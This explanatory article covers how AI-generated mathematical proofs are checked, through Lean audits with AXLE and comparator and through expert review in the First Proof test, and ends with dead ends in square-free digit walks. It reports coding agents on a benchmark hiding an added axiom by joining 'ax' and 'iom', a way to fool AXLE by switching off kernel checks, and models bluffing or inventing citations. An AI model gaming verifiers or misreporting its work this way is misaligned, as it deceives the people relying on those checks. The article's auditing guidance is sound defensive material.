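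Lemma 2.4 can also be proved without Jacobi symbols. Let T = 1 + 2 + … + m, and let R be the sum of the remainders of a·1, …, a·m on division by k. Then a·T = k·S + R. Because a is coprime to k, replacing every remainder r greater than m by k − r gives the numbers from 1 to m in some order, and their sum is T. Each of the U replacements changes the sum by k − 2r, which is odd, so R has the same parity as T + U. Since k is odd, a·T has the same parity as S + T + U, so S + U has the same parity as (a − 1)·T. This is even for odd a and has the same parity as T for even a, as the lemma requires.

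### What the kernel checked

| Part of the argument | Form | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma 2.5 | Lean | The kernel |
| Lemma 2.4 | Prose | Authors and readers |
| Lemmas of Eisenstein and Gauss–Schering | Citations | Mathematicians, over many decades |
| Final step from the two lemmas to the conjecture | Prose | Authors and readers |
| Geometry that leads to Nₖ(n) | Prose, in a 2022 journal article | Chen, Gendron and the journal |

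Chen and colleagues disclosed this division from the start. Their abstract describes only "the combinatorial identity" as formalised, and they emphasised this limit further in a July 2026 revision. They did not formalise Lemma 2.4 because it depends on the two classical lemmas, which would have taken extra work to write in Lean. They wanted to test the system's ability to find new proofs, "not library building".

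Mathlib has these lemmas only for prime numbers, as the Lean community's *Lemmas of Gauss and Eisenstein* shows. This was a real obstacle, because the conjecture also covers composite k such as 9 and 15. But the direct counting argument above needs neither lemma, so a complete formal proof was probably feasible.

Chen and colleagues also describe the formalised lemma as "equivalently" the number-theoretic content of the conjecture. This overstates the connection, as the case k = 5 and n = 4 shows. The conjecture excludes this case because n + 1 = 5 shares a factor with k. No pair meets the conditions, so N₅(4) = 0. Lemma 2.5 still holds, since F₅(5) − F₅(4) = 3 − 3 = 0, but the conjectured parity is wrong because ⌊6/4⌋ = 1 is odd and N₅(4) is even.

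Lemma 2.5 is therefore true even where the parity rule fails, so it cannot imply the rule by itself. At n = 4, Lemma 2.4 does not apply because 5 is not coprime to k, and F₅(5) is odd rather than even. Lemma 2.5 reduces the conjecture to a question about the parity of Fₖ, and Lemma 2.4 determines that parity. The gap in the formal proof matters little here, because a number theorist can check Lemma 2.4 by hand in a few minutes.

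### How to audit a Lean proof

Lean's developers recommend a series of increasingly strict checks in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. An audit has five steps, including reading the statement.

1. Check that the file compiles. The command `lake build` runs Lean on the whole project and reports any errors.
2. Check that the proof has no `sorry`. This keyword stands in for a missing proof, and Lean accepts it with only a warning.
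3. Check that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.
4. Check that the theorem in the solution is the one that somebody posed, with the same definitions.
5. Check that the posed statement is faithful to the mathematics. A person has to do this.

Compiling is a weak test because Lean lets users add their own axioms, notation and proof commands. A `sorry` can also be in a helper lemma, away from the theorem that the reader is looking at:

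```
theorem helper : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
theorem result : 2 + 2 = 5 := helper
#print axioms result
```

The second line looks like a finished proof. The third makes Lean list every axiom that `result` depends on, including those used by its helpers. The list contains `sorryAx`, the axiom that Lean substitutes for a missing proof.

A sound proof should use at most the axioms `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` allows related objects to become equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction, and `Classical.choice` provides an element of any non-empty collection. A proof that uses `Lean.trustCompiler` relies on the result of a compiled program, so the reader has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

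Searching a proof's text for the word "axiom" isn't enough to find every axiom it adds. Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) report in *AXLE* that on FormalQualBench, a benchmark by the company Math Inc., the coding agents Codex and OpenCode submitted solutions that compiled but used a workaround. One solution joined "ax" and "iom" while Lean was processing the file, then used the resulting axiom to finish the proof. A text search would miss this axiom, but it appears in the list of axioms the proof depends on.

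Step 4 guards against redefined names. A file can define its own `sqrt` function that returns its input unchanged, and then prove that `sqrt 4 = 4`. The theorem appears to contradict ordinary arithmetic, yet the proof compiles and the list of axioms contains nothing unexpected. A program can detect the mismatch only by comparing the definitions behind the names with those in a separate copy of the intended statement.

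### AXLE and comparator

Two tools automate steps 1 to 4. Axiom developed AXLE, the Axiom Lean Engine, for its own research and opened it to the public on 5 March 2026 (Schneidman, Xin and Cummins, 2026, *Releasing AXLE*). Its `verify_proof` function takes one file with the statement and another with the candidate proof. It rejects the candidate if the theorem differs from the statement, a proof is missing or the candidate uses an axiom outside the standard three.

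Users can relax these rules. According to Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, one option lets named theorems contain `sorry`, and errors inside those theorems then go unnoticed. A report that a proof passed AXLE should therefore include the settings.

Comparator comes from the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. It also takes a statement file, called the challenge, and a solution file. In the default procedure that Lean's *Comparator* sets out, the tool does the following:

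1. It builds both files in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what their code can do to the rest of the computer.
2. It exports the resulting definitions and proofs to a plain format.
3. It compares every definition that the theorem's statement uses in the two files.
4. It checks the solution's axioms against a permitted list.
5. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel again.

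Users can add a second kernel, nanoda, in case Lean's own has a bug. Lean also runs comparator automatically on solutions to its public formalisation benchmark. The repository for *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials* includes a comparator command for each of its six proofs, so outsiders can repeat the checks.

AXLE skips the last step and assumes that every theorem in the file has already passed the kernel, which makes it much faster. On 1,000 requests from AXLE's normal use, its median time was 0.97 seconds, compared with 95.7 seconds for comparator. Comparator ran out of time on 62 requests, and the two tools agreed on the other 938. Both rejected the candidate in 880 of those, so only 58 cases show them agreeing on an accepted proof.

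A third tool, SafeVerify, rejected seven proofs that the other two accepted. The proofs were fine, but Lean renames private helper lemmas when it compiles a file under a different name, and this caused the rejections.

AXLE can be fooled deliberately. Xin and colleagues give an example that switches off kernel checking and adds a "theorem" stating `False`, from which anything follows. AXLE accepts it, but a tool that reruns the kernel rejects it. They haven't seen this in normal use and consider it a rare problem for AI-generated proofs. Lean's developers are more cautious and class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, alongside deliberate attempts to mislead. The FormalQualBench incident supports their caution, even though AXLE would have caught that particular trick. Running comparator usually takes an extra minute or two, which is worthwhile for an announced result,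 particularly when the company announcing it also developed AXLE.

Neither tool can carry out step 5. Comparator's guarantee holds only if the challenge file is correct, and for these results AxiomProver wrote that file (`problem.lean`) as well as `solution.lean`. If it had misstated the conjecture in the same way in both files, they would still match.

Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof are especially easy to get wrong. Suppose a challenge asks the solver to fill in a statement A and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to A. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can define A as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Lean's developers warn that a person or another checker has to review such answers.

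### Reading the statement of Lemma 2.5

The July revision explains how the Lean version of Lemma 2.5 handles whole-number arithmetic and covers the AXLE and axiom checks. A reader can test the main points with a few lines of code. One way to write Fₖ(a) in Lean is:

```
def F (k a : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 ((k - 1) / 2), (a * i + (k - 1) / 2) / k

#eval F 5 3 - F 5 2
```

`Finset.Icc 1 ((k - 1) / 2)` is the set of whole numbers from 1 to m, and the last line should print 1.

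The division in Fₖ(a) rounds down, as the definition requires, although the same rounding would have made the fractions in Fel's conjecture wrong. The other division, (k − 1)/2, has no remainder because k is odd.

Subtraction needs more thought. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean returns 0 whenever the true answer would be below zero:

```
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := rfl
```

Fₖ(n + 1) is never smaller than Fₖ(n), because increasing the value of a never lowers any term of the sum. If it were smaller, the Lean statement would replace the negative difference by 0 and no longer match the prose. k − 1 is never negative either, because k is at least 1.

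Third, the proof never uses one of its hypotheses. Axiom's input required both n and n + 1 to be coprime to k. In `solution.lean`, AxiomProver put an underscore before the name of this hypothesis, which is Lean's convention for marking something as unused. A check by hand confirms that the hypothesis is unnecessary. If n·b leaves remainder 0, the corresponding terms of the two sums are equal, and no valid pair starts with b.

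The file never uses the coprimality hypothesis. An unused hypothesis does no harm to a theorem, since anyone can delete it and get a stronger result. But without coprimality the conjecture is false for k = 5 and n = 4, so any proof of the full conjecture has to use it, and this file can't contain one.

Chen and colleagues require b₁ and b₂ to be positive, while Chen and Gendron don't. The two versions agree, because if b₂ is at most m and b₁ + b₂ is at least m + 1, then b₁ is at least 1, and the same argument works for b₂.

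### Proofs that assume other results

Axiom has since dealt with results that Mathlib lacks in another way, by telling the system to assume them. In *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes*, Angdinata, Chen and colleagues (2026) study which primes appear, ignoring minus signs, among the whole numbers τ(1), τ(2), τ(3) and so on. These are the coefficients of q, q², q³ and so on when q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴⋯ is multiplied out. Their theorem bounds the number of such primes up to X by a constant times X^(13/22), which is a vanishing share of all primes up to X as X grows.

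The theorem assumes the abc conjecture. For coprime whole numbers a, b and c with a + b = c, the conjecture limits how large c can be compared with the product of the distinct primes dividing any of them. The proof also needs a result by Xiong.

An odd prime can appear only as τ(p²ʲ), up to sign, for a prime p and some j ≥ 1. Xiong's Proposition 5.4 bounds the number of primes that come from j ≥ 3. For j = 1, τ(p²) = τ(p)² − p¹¹, so a value can be small only if p¹¹ is close to a perfect square, and the abc conjecture implies that this is rare. The case j = 2 is similar.

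The input files contained instructions to assume the abc conjecture and Xiong's Proposition 5.4 wherever AxiomProver needed them. AxiomProver then formalised the theorem and the two lemmas used to prove it. Lean's kernel therefore checked that the bound follows from both assumptions, but the paper's title and theorem mention only the abc conjecture.

There are two common ways to write an assumption in Lean, and an auditor has to look for them in different places:

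```
theorem version1 (h : Assumption) : Result := ...

axiom h : Assumption
theorem version2 : Result := ...
```

The assumption is part of the statement in `version1`, so the list of axioms can contain only the standard ones. `version2` declares the assumption as an axiom instead, so the statement looks unconditional and the assumption appears only when someone prints the axioms. AXLE rejects such an axiom by default but has a setting that accepts axioms declared in the statement file. Comparator accepts it only if the user adds it to the permitted list.

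Each assumption needs a separate faithfulness check. If the Lean version of a published result is false, perhaps because it omits a condition, any statement may be derivable from it, and the kernel will accept the derivation. Published mathematics can also be wrong. Axiom Math's *Selected publications* reports that in October 2026 the company's engineers were formalising a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a result about the building blocks of finite groups, when they found counterexamples to one of the proof's assertions. Other proofs of the theorem remain valid, and Axiom developed a new one. If the engineers had assumed the assertion to save time, Lean would not have flagged the error.

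Axiom's own list doesn't always state how many assumptions a conditional proof relies on. It labels one September 2026 result "conditional on two stated literature inputs", but describes two others from that month only as verified "assuming existing literature".

The same method would have suited the Chen–Gendron conjecture. If the lemmas of Eisenstein and Gauss–Schering had been stated as assumptions, the kernel could have checked the rest of the number theory, including Lemma 2.4 and the final step.

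## Checking proofs written in ordinary prose: Aletheia, OpenAI and the First Proof test

Aletheia and OpenAI's internal model wrote their February 2026 proofs in prose and supplied no Lean files, so readers have to check everything themselves. For the Chen–Gendron proof, readers have to check only one of the two main lemmas.

Mathematicians normally leave this work to journal referees, who read the proof and advise the editor to accept it, return it for changes or reject it. Few referees check every line. They look for the hardest step, try the argument on small cases, and ask where it uses each assumption. A proof that never uses an essential assumption must contain a mistake, even if nobody has found it yet. Verdicts vary in severity because a specialist can fill some gaps in an afternoon, while others invalidate the proof. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng and colleagues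 say that peer review in mathematics usually takes more than a year.

### Aletheia's loop

Aletheia first uses a language model to check its proofs. In its loop of generator, verifier and reviser, the verifier reads each candidate solution without the long chain of reasoning that produced it. The reviser's corrected proofs go back to the verifier.

Feng and colleagues observed that a model can often find errors in its own work if the check is separate from the original reasoning. They offer two possible explanations. Training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing when it has no answer. Or a long chain of reasoning may act as misleading evidence for its own conclusion, so that the model assigns too high a probability to a wrong answer.

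The loop improves results even when the underlying model stays the same. Gemini Deep Think, run without the loop but with a similar amount of computation, failed on all three prompts that had led Aletheia to its eigenweights paper.

### Accuracy and typical errors

Human experts graded Aletheia on two sets of problems. One of them, IMO-ProofBench Advanced, has 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Aletheia scored 95.1%, while the version of Deep Think that reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 had scored 65.7%. Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of the 30 problems and scored 98.3% on those.

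FutureMath Basic, DeepMind's internal set of doctoral-level exercises, was harder. Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of them and scored just over 82% on the ones it answered, so it solved roughly half of all the exercises and gave wrong answers, which its verifier had approved, to about one in ten.

Aletheia made far more errors on research problems. Its verifier passed 212 candidate solutions to Erdős problems in December 2025. Of the 200 that mathematicians could clearly grade, 68.5% had fundamental flaws. DeepMind has since moved Aletheia to stronger base models.

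Citations are a common weak point. Without web access, one of DeepMind's models supported a claim about knots by citing a nonexistent paper, complete with volume and page numbers. Web access alone did not solve this. After extensive training in using search tools, the model invented far fewer papers but still misquoted real ones. One answer relied on a "classical result" from a 1976 paper by Galambos. The paper exists but doesn't contain the result, so a reader who checked only that the reference was real would miss the error.

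Aletheia also tends to misread ambiguous questions in the way that is easiest to answer. The resulting proof can be valid but useless, and a verifier that checks only the reasoning will not detect the misreading.

### How First Proof worked

These figures come from DeepMind's own tests, whereas outsiders set the questions for First Proof. Its eleven organisers include Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, Lauren Williams of Harvard and Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal in 2014. The organisers took no funding for the project and had no paid work with AI companies while it ran.

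The ten questions in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) came from the organisers' own research. Most are lemmas from larger papers that had not yet appeared. The organisers had already proved each one in about five pages or less, so the questions were unpublished but not open. A correct answer shows that a system can prove something it could not look up. It may add a new proof to mathematics, but not a new theorem. Question 7 comes closest to an open problem, because Shmuel Weinberger had listed it as one in a 2023 book before solving it with two colleagues.

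On 5 February the organisers published the questions and posted their answers in encrypted form. Encryption kept the answers out of search results during the test and prevented the organisers from changing them later without being noticed. They released the key just before midnight, Pacific time, on 13 February. DeepMind's team had e-mailed them its proofs 52 minutes earlier, and OpenAI posted its proofs one minute after the release, so neither set could have drawn on the official solutions.

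Participants could use any system and let it search the web. The organisers asked for complete transcripts but set no formal grading scheme. They described the exercise as an experiment rather than a benchmark.

The organisers could not keep every answer completely hidden. They had tried about 20 candidate questions on commercial models, whose providers keep chats for a few days or weeks. A short sketch of the answer to question 1 had once been on Hairer's website. Joe Kileel's question 9 extends a theorem he and colleagues published in 2024. In the organisers' own tests, the best AI answer to question 10 was better than the official one, but Tamara Kolda, who set the question, then found the AI answer's main idea in an older preprint.

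Those tests used public models, Gemini 3 Deep Think and GPT-5.2 Pro. *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reports that only questions 9 and 10 received correct proofs. Closely related results for both were already in the literature. The sketch for question 1 did not lead to a correct proof. GPT-5.2 Pro cited it as if it were a detailed proof, which no journal would accept.

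### Question 4: combining polynomials

Question 4, set by Nikhil Srivastava of the University of California, Berkeley, needs only school algebra to state. It concerns polynomials whose roots are all real, and a rule that combines two polynomials p and q of the same degree into a third, p ⊞ q. For quadratics the rule is:

```
(x² + a₁x + a₂) ⊞ (x² + b₁x + b₂) = x² + (a₁ + b₁)x + (a₂ + b₂ + a₁b₁/2)
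```

The quadratics x² − 3x, with roots 0 and 3, and x² − 4x, with roots 0 and 4, combine to x² − 7x + 6, with roots 1 and 6. The gaps between the roots are 3, 4 and 5, and 3² + 4² = 5². For every pair of quadratics, the squares of their gaps add up to the square of the gap in the combined quadratic.

Polynomials of higher degree have many gaps, so Srivastava's question uses a single number for how crowded the roots λ₁, λ₂, …, λₙ are:

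```
Φ(p) = Σᵢ ( Σ (j ≠ i) 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ) )²
```

Φ is large when roots lie close together, and the question sets it to infinity if two roots coincide. Its reciprocal 1/Φ therefore measures how spread out the roots are. For a quadratic, 1/Φ is half the squared gap. The question asks whether, in every degree,

```
1/Φ(p ⊞ q) ≥ 1/Φ(p) + 1/Φ(q)
```

Quadratics always give equality, but cubics can give a strict inequality. For example, x³ − 3x + 2 and x³ − 3x − 2 each have a repeated root, so the right side is 0. They combine to x³ − 6x, whose roots are 0 and ±√6, so the left side is 4/3.

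The inequality resembles Stam's inequality, a classical result about sums of independent random variables. In the organisers' tests, GPT-5.2 Pro's answer was an attempt to adapt a known proof of Stam's result. It contained three pages of standard facts, followed by a false claim about how to calculate Φ and a claim, given without details, that a standard technique would finish the argument.

Srivastava had a more general reason to reject the approach. The inequality fails for some polynomials with non-real roots, so any valid proof must use the fact that the roots are real, and this one didn't. It also omitted the quantities for p and q that the comparison needs, so repairing individual steps could not have fixed it. OpenAI's internal model later produced a different attempt that the company considers probably correct.

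### The results

In the table, "correct" for Aletheia means that the experts consulted by DeepMind's team considered the proof publishable after minor revisions. Some of those experts had links to Google. The fractions show how many experts agreed. OpenAI's column gives the company's own assessment of 20 February, made after feedback from outside experts. "Unconfirmed" means that OpenAI submitted a proof but did not list it as probably correct. The company said several attempts were still under review.

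| Question and who set it | Aletheia | OpenAI's internal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does a smooth shift of a certain random field change which events have probability zero? (Hairer) | No solution | Unconfirmed |
| 2. Can one function pass a test against every member of an infinite family? (Nelson) | Correct, 4/4 | First thought correct, then withdrawn |
| 3. Is there a natural random process with a given long-run distribution? (Williams) | No solution | Unconfirmed |
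| 4. Does the inequality for the spread of roots always hold? (Srivastava) | No solution | Probably correct |
| 5. How can one describe a certain layering of objects with symmetries? (Blumberg) | Correct, 4/4 | Probably correct |
| 6. Does every network contain a large set of nodes with weak links among themselves? (Spielman) | No solution | Probably correct |
| 7. Can certain groups with an element of order 2 arise from a certain kind of manifold? (Weinberger) | Correct, 3/3 | Unconfirmed |
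| 8. Can one smooth certain surfaces made of flat pieces in four dimensions? (Abouzaid) | Disputed, 5/7 | Unconfirmed |
| 9. Can equations of limited degree detect when scaling factors have a product form? (Kileel) | Correct, 4/4 | Probably correct |
| 10. How can one speed up a calculation on data with missing entries? (Kolda) | Correct, 2/2 | Probably correct |

The expert counts come from the summary table in Feng and colleagues' report on First Proof. For questions 2 and 5, the report's text mentions only three experts.

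Together, the two developers can plausibly claim to have solved eight of the ten questions, all except 1 and 3. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that Williams was surprised that each system had solved several questions the other had not. An outside team, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, reported AI solutions to questions 3 and 10 in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, but these were still under audit.

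Aletheia's score of six and OpenAI's score of five don't show which system is better, because OpenAI's researchers gave their model some guidance during the runs, while DeepMind reports no human help in writing Aletheia's proofs. DeepMind also ran two versions, Aletheia A and Aletheia B, on different Gemini models and counted the better proof for each question. Both versions answered the same six questions. Of the resulting 12 proofs, experts accepted eight (four from each version), rejected three and disagreed about one.

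Aletheia left four questions unanswered, so its readers had less to check, and it gave a good proof for at least five of the six it answered. OpenAI submitted ten proofs, and a reader without expert help would have had to work out which were good.

### The withdrawn proof of question 2

In Question 2, Paul Nelson of Aarhus University asks for a single function W that works for every member π of an infinite family. W works if, for each π, one can choose a second function V that makes an integral built from W and V finite and never zero. If W could depend on π, the problem would be much easier, with a well-known solution. Some of the public models' attempts solved this easier version, sometimes without noting the change.

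In its best attempt in the organisers' tests, GPT-5.2 Pro found a suitable W. It then had to show that a certain integral is not zero for some V. It proposed choosing V so that the quantity inside the integral is constant wherever it isn't zero, which would rule out cancellation.

Nelson tested this idea in the smallest case, n = 1. There the integral becomes a Gauss sum, a sum of numbers on a circle in the complex plane. A typical Gauss sum, for the prime 5, is

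```
e(1/5) − e(2/5) − e(3/5) + e(4/5) = √5,   where e(t) = cos(2πt) + i·sin(2πt)
```

The sum is not zero, but its four terms all differ, so an argument that needs them to be equal can't prove that it is nonzero. Nelson then traced the mistake to a supposedly standard existence result in the attempt, under which V would have a property that it never has.

OpenAI's internal model made a separate attempt at question 2. On 14 February Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that six of the ten proofs, including this one, had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians were already questioning at least one of the six that day. Six days later OpenAI announced that it now believed the proof of question 2 was wrong, citing the organisers' official commentary and further community analysis. The announcement did not identify the faulty step, so it does not show whether the internal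 model had repeated GPT-5.2 Pro's mistake.

Nelson already knew where the difficulty lay and had published a description of a tempting mistake, which gave readers of this proof an advantage. With an open problem, they would lack that advantage until someone discovered the tempting mistakes.

Aletheia A reached the same conclusion by a different argument. Its proof assumes that the integral is zero for every shifted copy of one standard choice of V. A calculation with finite Fourier sums then shows that a certain average would have to be both zero and positive, which is impossible, so at least one shifted copy gives a non-zero integral. The experts' only corrections were precise theorem numbers for two citations.

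### A false step in question 7

Aletheia's proofs went through an extra machine check before any expert read them. DeepMind's team instructed Gemini 3 Deep Think to act as a reviewer for a leading journal, check each proof line by line and judge it correct, fixable or wrong. If a proof was judged fixable, the model also wrote a corrected version. This check removed an attempt by Aletheia B at question 3.

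It did not catch the fatal error in Aletheia A's answer to question 7. Deep Think labelled that proof fixable and rewrote it, but the error remained.

Question 7 is about closed manifolds, which are higher-dimensional relatives of surfaces such as the sphere. Every manifold has a universal cover, a larger space that unwraps all its loops. In this question, the cover must give the same result as a single point on a standard algebraic test, so its Euler characteristic is 1. For a finite shape, the Euler characteristic is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces, with the signs continuing to alternate in higher dimensions.

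An element of order 2 in the group produces a symmetry of the universal cover that moves every point and returns each to its place when applied twice. On a finite shape, such a symmetry pairs up the corners, edges and faces, so the Euler characteristic must be even. For example, swapping opposite points of a sphere is such a symmetry, and the sphere's Euler characteristic is 2. Aletheia A applied the same rule to the universal cover. Since the cover's Euler characteristic is 1, which is odd, it concluded that no such manifold exists.

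The rule requires some form of finiteness, and the cover in question 7 is infinite. Weinberger's commentary describes an infinite shape with a symmetry of this kind, where both the original shape and the one made by gluing its paired points together have an Euler characteristic of 1. Weinberger also explained that a family of similar arguments must fail because known examples satisfy everything these arguments use, yet contradict their conclusion. Aletheia B found a valid proof, but it used about ten times as much computation as the most DeepMind had previously recorded for the agent.

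Researchers have since used this pair of proofs to test AI checkers. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested its checker on an edited version of the flawed proof. Researchers who already knew where the error was had to narrow the search by removing the proof's second argument, which depended on the first, and adding a background assumption that specialists take for granted. The paper warns that without these changes, the checker could easily object to the missing assumption and overlook the real error.

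### Where the experts disagreed

Question 8 is about surfaces made of flat pieces in four-dimensional space, with exactly four pieces meeting at every corner. Each piece is Lagrangian, a geometric condition that comes from classical mechanics. The problem is whether one can always smooth the corners and edges while keeping this condition.

Smoothing the surface near a single corner is fairly easy, but making the smoothed corners fit together along the edges is difficult. Abouzaid found gaps at this point in the best attempts by public models. One attempt assumed that the regions around corners and edges could be kept apart, and another changed the surface near a corner in a way that spoiled the next step.

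Three specialists approved Aletheia B's proof before the deadline. A mathematician at Google had reservations, so DeepMind's team asked for more opinions and ended up with seven. Three of the four specialists in the field and two of the three mathematicians from neighbouring fields called the proof correct. The other two considered it incomplete because it gave too little detail, particularly about the edges.

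None of the seven pointed to a false statement. According to Feng and colleagues, the experts essentially agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about what counts as a minor revision. Most found parts of the argument vague and did not want it published without changes. "Five of seven" is therefore a vote on how much an author may leave to the reader, not a 71% probability that the theorem is true.

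The experts' first impressions were also unreliable. DeepMind's team recorded nine verdicts on individual proofs by Aletheia A and Aletheia B in its e-mail of 13 February, and later reversed three of them:

- **Question 7, Aletheia B:** The team had guessed that the proof was wrong, because it arrived late and they had little expertise in the area. It was correct.
- **Question 8, Aletheia A:** Three experts had approved the proof after a quick look. On closer reading, it had too many gaps.
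- **Question 10, Aletheia A:** A misunderstanding with one expert had led the team to mark a correct proof as wrong. The experts later preferred it to Aletheia B's proof.

Machine-written prose makes quick judgments especially risky. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Howlett that models overstate the results they cite and bury crucial mistakes in tedious calculations. Confident use of advanced terms is some evidence that a human author understands them, but Abouzaid found that this doesn't hold for models, which use the terms fluently and still make mistakes that no person who understood them would make.

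### The second round, and Axiom's absence

Axiom has no known entry in First Proof. Howlett noted that start-ups working on AI for mathematics were conspicuously absent from the first round. The second round tested four systems, none of them from Axiom or Google.

The organisers tightened the rules for that round. They ran every system themselves between 28 May and 1 June 2026, with a limit of 24 hours and no human interaction after the start. Entrants could use only publicly available models. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and academic teams from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, UCLA and Princeton entered programs that coordinate calls to public models.

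Thirty mathematicians then graded 39 solutions. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot or Badger, so that referees didn't know which system had written a proof. Two or three referees read each solution, and its final grade was essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The organisers also had the human solutions refereed.

At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, meaning that its solution needed minor revisions at most. Scientific American credited the best model with six or seven. The best solutions to two more problems needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining one, a metric geometry problem by Larry Guth. One proof, in the theory of random processes, used a new approach that impressed the referees.

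The referees' complaints in *First Proof Second Batch* match the trouble with question 8. Many solutions covered routine steps in great detail but gave little explanation of the hardest step, sometimes only a remark that it followed from "standard arguments". Several solutions to one problem copied phrasing and labels, without citation, from an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set it. The organisers said they would have treated this as plagiarism in a human submission. They scheduled a third round for August to October 2026.

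### Expert reading compared with a Lean check

Lean would have rejected Aletheia A's first-round proof of question 7, because the proof's key claim is false without further assumptions. A Lean proof of question 8 also could not have left the edges vague, because Lean's kernel accepts only complete arguments and has no intermediate grade such as "minor revisions".

Experts caught other problems that Lean would have missed. Aletheia B used an outdated definition of "slice filtration" in question 5. If a Lean file had used the same definition, the kernel could have accepted a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Lean also could not have detected that the best public answer to question 10 failed to credit the source of its main idea.

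Some of the questions don't have a fixed statement to formalise. Question 5 asks the solver to define something, then state and prove a theorem about it, and question 10 asks for an explanation of a method. Question 3 asks for a "nontrivial" random process, meaning one whose rules don't already contain the formula for the desired result. Public models answered it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that can produce almost any distribution because it takes the formula as its input. Williams, who set the question, rejected this at once. The models also tried a variant that replaced the formula with an equivalent one. A Lean statement would have needed a definition of "nontrivial" precise enough to exclude both.

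Expert reading takes more time for each proof. In the second round, 30 referees met for two days at Harvard and spent about 60 person-days on 39 solutions, or roughly a day and a half per solution. That is quick by journal standards, but the organisers had to bring the right specialists together. In the first round, DeepMind's team took until 24 February to publish its revised verdicts. The amount of material also adds to the work. Litt estimated that the models in the first round had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" alongside their successes.

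With Lean, most of the work comes before the check. Anyone can rerun a finished proof through comparator in a minute or two, even without understanding the mathematics. Writing the file takes much longer, up to almost nine hours for AxiomProver's Putnam proofs, even though Mathlib covers undergraduate mathematics well. For research topics that Mathlib doesn't cover, somebody also has to formalise the definitions, and an expert has to read them.

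A Lean check doesn't remove the need for a readable proof either. Aristotle's formal proof of Erdős problem 728 gave good grounds for believing the result, but the code made it hard to see how new or complex the argument was. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* therefore presents the argument in prose, which was written with a good deal of help from ChatGPT and checked by hand.

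## Checking whether a problem was still open: dead ends in square-free digit walks

Checking a proof in Lean, or having a referee read it line by line, won't necessarily reveal that the theorem was already proved. Lean's kernel accepted AxiomProver's entire proof about dead ends, but someone had proved the theorem 79 years earlier.

### Digit walks and dead ends

A number is square-free if no perfect square larger than 1 divides it. A square-free digit walk starts at a square-free number and appends one digit at a time on the right, keeping every number square-free. For example, a walk can begin 5, 51, 519, since 51 = 3 × 17 and 519 = 3 × 173. Appending 6 to 5 would fail because 56 is a multiple of 4, and appending 3 to 51 would fail because 513 is a multiple of 9.

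In *Walking to infinity along some number theory sequences*, Miller, Peng and colleagues (2024) conjectured that some square-free digit walk never ends. A walk ends when it reaches a dead end, a square-free number N for which none of the numbers 10N, 10N + 1, …, 10N + 9 is square-free. Their example is 231546210170694222, which a walk can reach from 2.

Miller and colleagues used a random model to estimate how often walks get stuck. In it, each of the ten candidates is independently square-free with probability 6/π² ≈ 0.608, the density of square-free numbers. All ten then fail with a probability of about 8.6 × 10⁻⁵. Chen and colleagues multiplied this by 6/π², since N must be square-free too, and predicted a density of dead ends of 5.2 × 10⁻⁵. The true density is 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, about 40,000 times smaller.

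### Why the digits do not fail independently

The ten candidates are consecutive numbers, so a large square can divide at most one of them. Only squares of primes matter here, and from 7² = 49 upward each can rule out one digit at most. The three smaller ones do only slightly better:

- 4 rules out the digits 0, 4 and 8 if N is even, and 2 and 6 if N is odd.
- 9 rules out exactly one digit, somewhere from 1 to 8.
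- 25 rules out 0 if N is a multiple of 5, rules out 5 if N ends in 2 or 7, and otherwise rules out nothing.

Together they rule out at most five digits, so at least five larger primes must each rule out a different one of the remaining digits. The example above uses 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, the five smallest available.

A rough calculation gives most of the true density. For about one N in 36, divisibility by 4, 9 and 25 rules out all but five digits. The chance that the squares of larger primes rule out those five is about 4.2 in 100 million, and multiplying the two gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁹. The rest of the density comes from values of N with more than five digits left.

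A square-free number N that shares no factor with 10 can't be a dead end, because appending 0 gives 10N, which is also square-free. The random model gives these numbers the same chance of being dead ends as any other.

Miller and colleagues knew that their independence assumption was only approximate. For numbers up to a million, they found that appending a random digit gives a square-free number about 63.1% of the time if the original number is square-free, and 57.1% of the time if it is not. The gap is small for a single digit, but the assumption fails completely for dead ends, where none of the ten possible digits gives a square-free number.

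A random model does work if it treats the primes, rather than the digits, as independent. *Density of large holes among power-free lattice points* (Cellarosi, 2026) describes one such model, due to the probabilist Geoffrey Grimmett. For each prime p, one picks a random remainder on division by p² and strikes out every number that has it. The probability of any fixed finite pattern of surviving and struck-out numbers then equals the density of the corresponding pattern of square-free and non-square-free numbers among the whole numbers.

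### The density formula

For a set S of digits, let C(S) be the density of numbers N such that N is square-free and so is 10N + d for every d in S. The density of dead ends is

```
c = Σ (over all sets S of digits) (−1)^|S| · C(S)
```

where |S| is the number of digits in S. This is inclusion–exclusion. Start with all square-free N, and for each digit subtract those N for which the digit works. Numbers with two working digits then come off twice, so add them back once for each pair of digits, and continue with alternating signs up to all ten digits. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets.

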